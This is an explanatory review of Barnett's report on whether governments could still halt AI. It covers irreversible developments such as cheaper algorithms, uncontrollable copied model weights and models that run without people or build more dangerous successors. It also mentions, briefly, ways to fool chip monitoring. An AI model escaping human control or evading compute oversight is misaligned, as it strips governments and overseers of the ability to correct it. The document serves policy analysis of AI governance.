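In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they wanted to in a few years. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt and published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. He assumes a similar scheme, lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

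| Area | Almost impossible to undo | Difficult to undo | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites, failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one, releasing one, releasing one that can run without people | None | None |
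| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it, geopolitical change | Company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone could train an equally dangerous model within the limit after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or less than 14 months at the fastest. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms.

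Barnett thinks governments will struggle to contain a dangerous model once a developer has trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can do enough AI research to build a more dangerous successor.

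Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power, and to use AI-generated persuasion to defend their interests. He still calls their influence reversible, but society's dependence on AI difficult to undo. He doesn't explain these ratings, but they are plausible. Voters can replace politicians who are close to an industry, and Trump's government tightened its controls on Nvidia within days of Huang's resignation. A hospital or an army that has rebuilt its work around AI cannot go back so quickly.

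By Barnett's own account, however, company influence and dependence reinforce each other. Even temporary influence can do permanent damage. If a company used a few years of power over politicians to prevent a limit on training, a dangerous model might already exist by the time it lost that power.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument is hard to test, since someone could have made it just as well five years ago and could make it again in five years. Some trends also work against his thesis. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide, and a few factories make nearly all the best chips. He replies that even if most chips stay in large data centres, the number elsewhere could grow large enough for a secret training run.

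Another obstacle is that a government might refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### Has wider use made AI more popular?

So far, opposition to AI has not shrunk as more people use it, which is evidence against the idea that dependence makes a halt politically impossible. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, although the share who had tried ChatGPT had nearly doubled since 2023. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them.

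Wider use may cause opposition, as more people see AI make mistakes, worry about their jobs or pay higher electricity bills. Barnett accepts that such harms could offset public support. But the surveys don't show whether the people who used AI were the ones who became worried, and people who vote against a nearby data centre don't necessarily want to stop AI.

People can also dislike a technology and still depend on it. An office worker might fear what AI will do to their career but be unable to finish the day's work without it. That worker would probably oppose switching off existing models but could support a ban on training better ones, since the ban would take nothing away immediately. Dependence is therefore a much stronger obstacle to halting all use than to halting training.

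### The Collingridge dilemma

The general problem is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, the economy has adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

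Leaded petrol followed this pattern. The evidence of harm was weak in 1925, and by the 1970s a large industry had been built around it. But it was still possible to control it then, and doing so cost oil companies far less than they had predicted. Forecasts of the harm a halt would do to the AI industry may be exaggerated too.

AI could be a harder case than petrol, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. But a government that acts early on weak evidence may ban something harmless, as the FDA nearly did with saccharin.

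Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions they could later correct, and to keep a technology changeable even after it is widely adopted, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Barnett's recommendations fit this advice. He wants governments to track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production concentrated, make developers report what their models can do, and start talks with China. None of these measures stops AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little.

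They do have political drawbacks, though. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft would gain customers who had no other way to get the best chips, and governments would depend even more on the companies they might one day have to stop.
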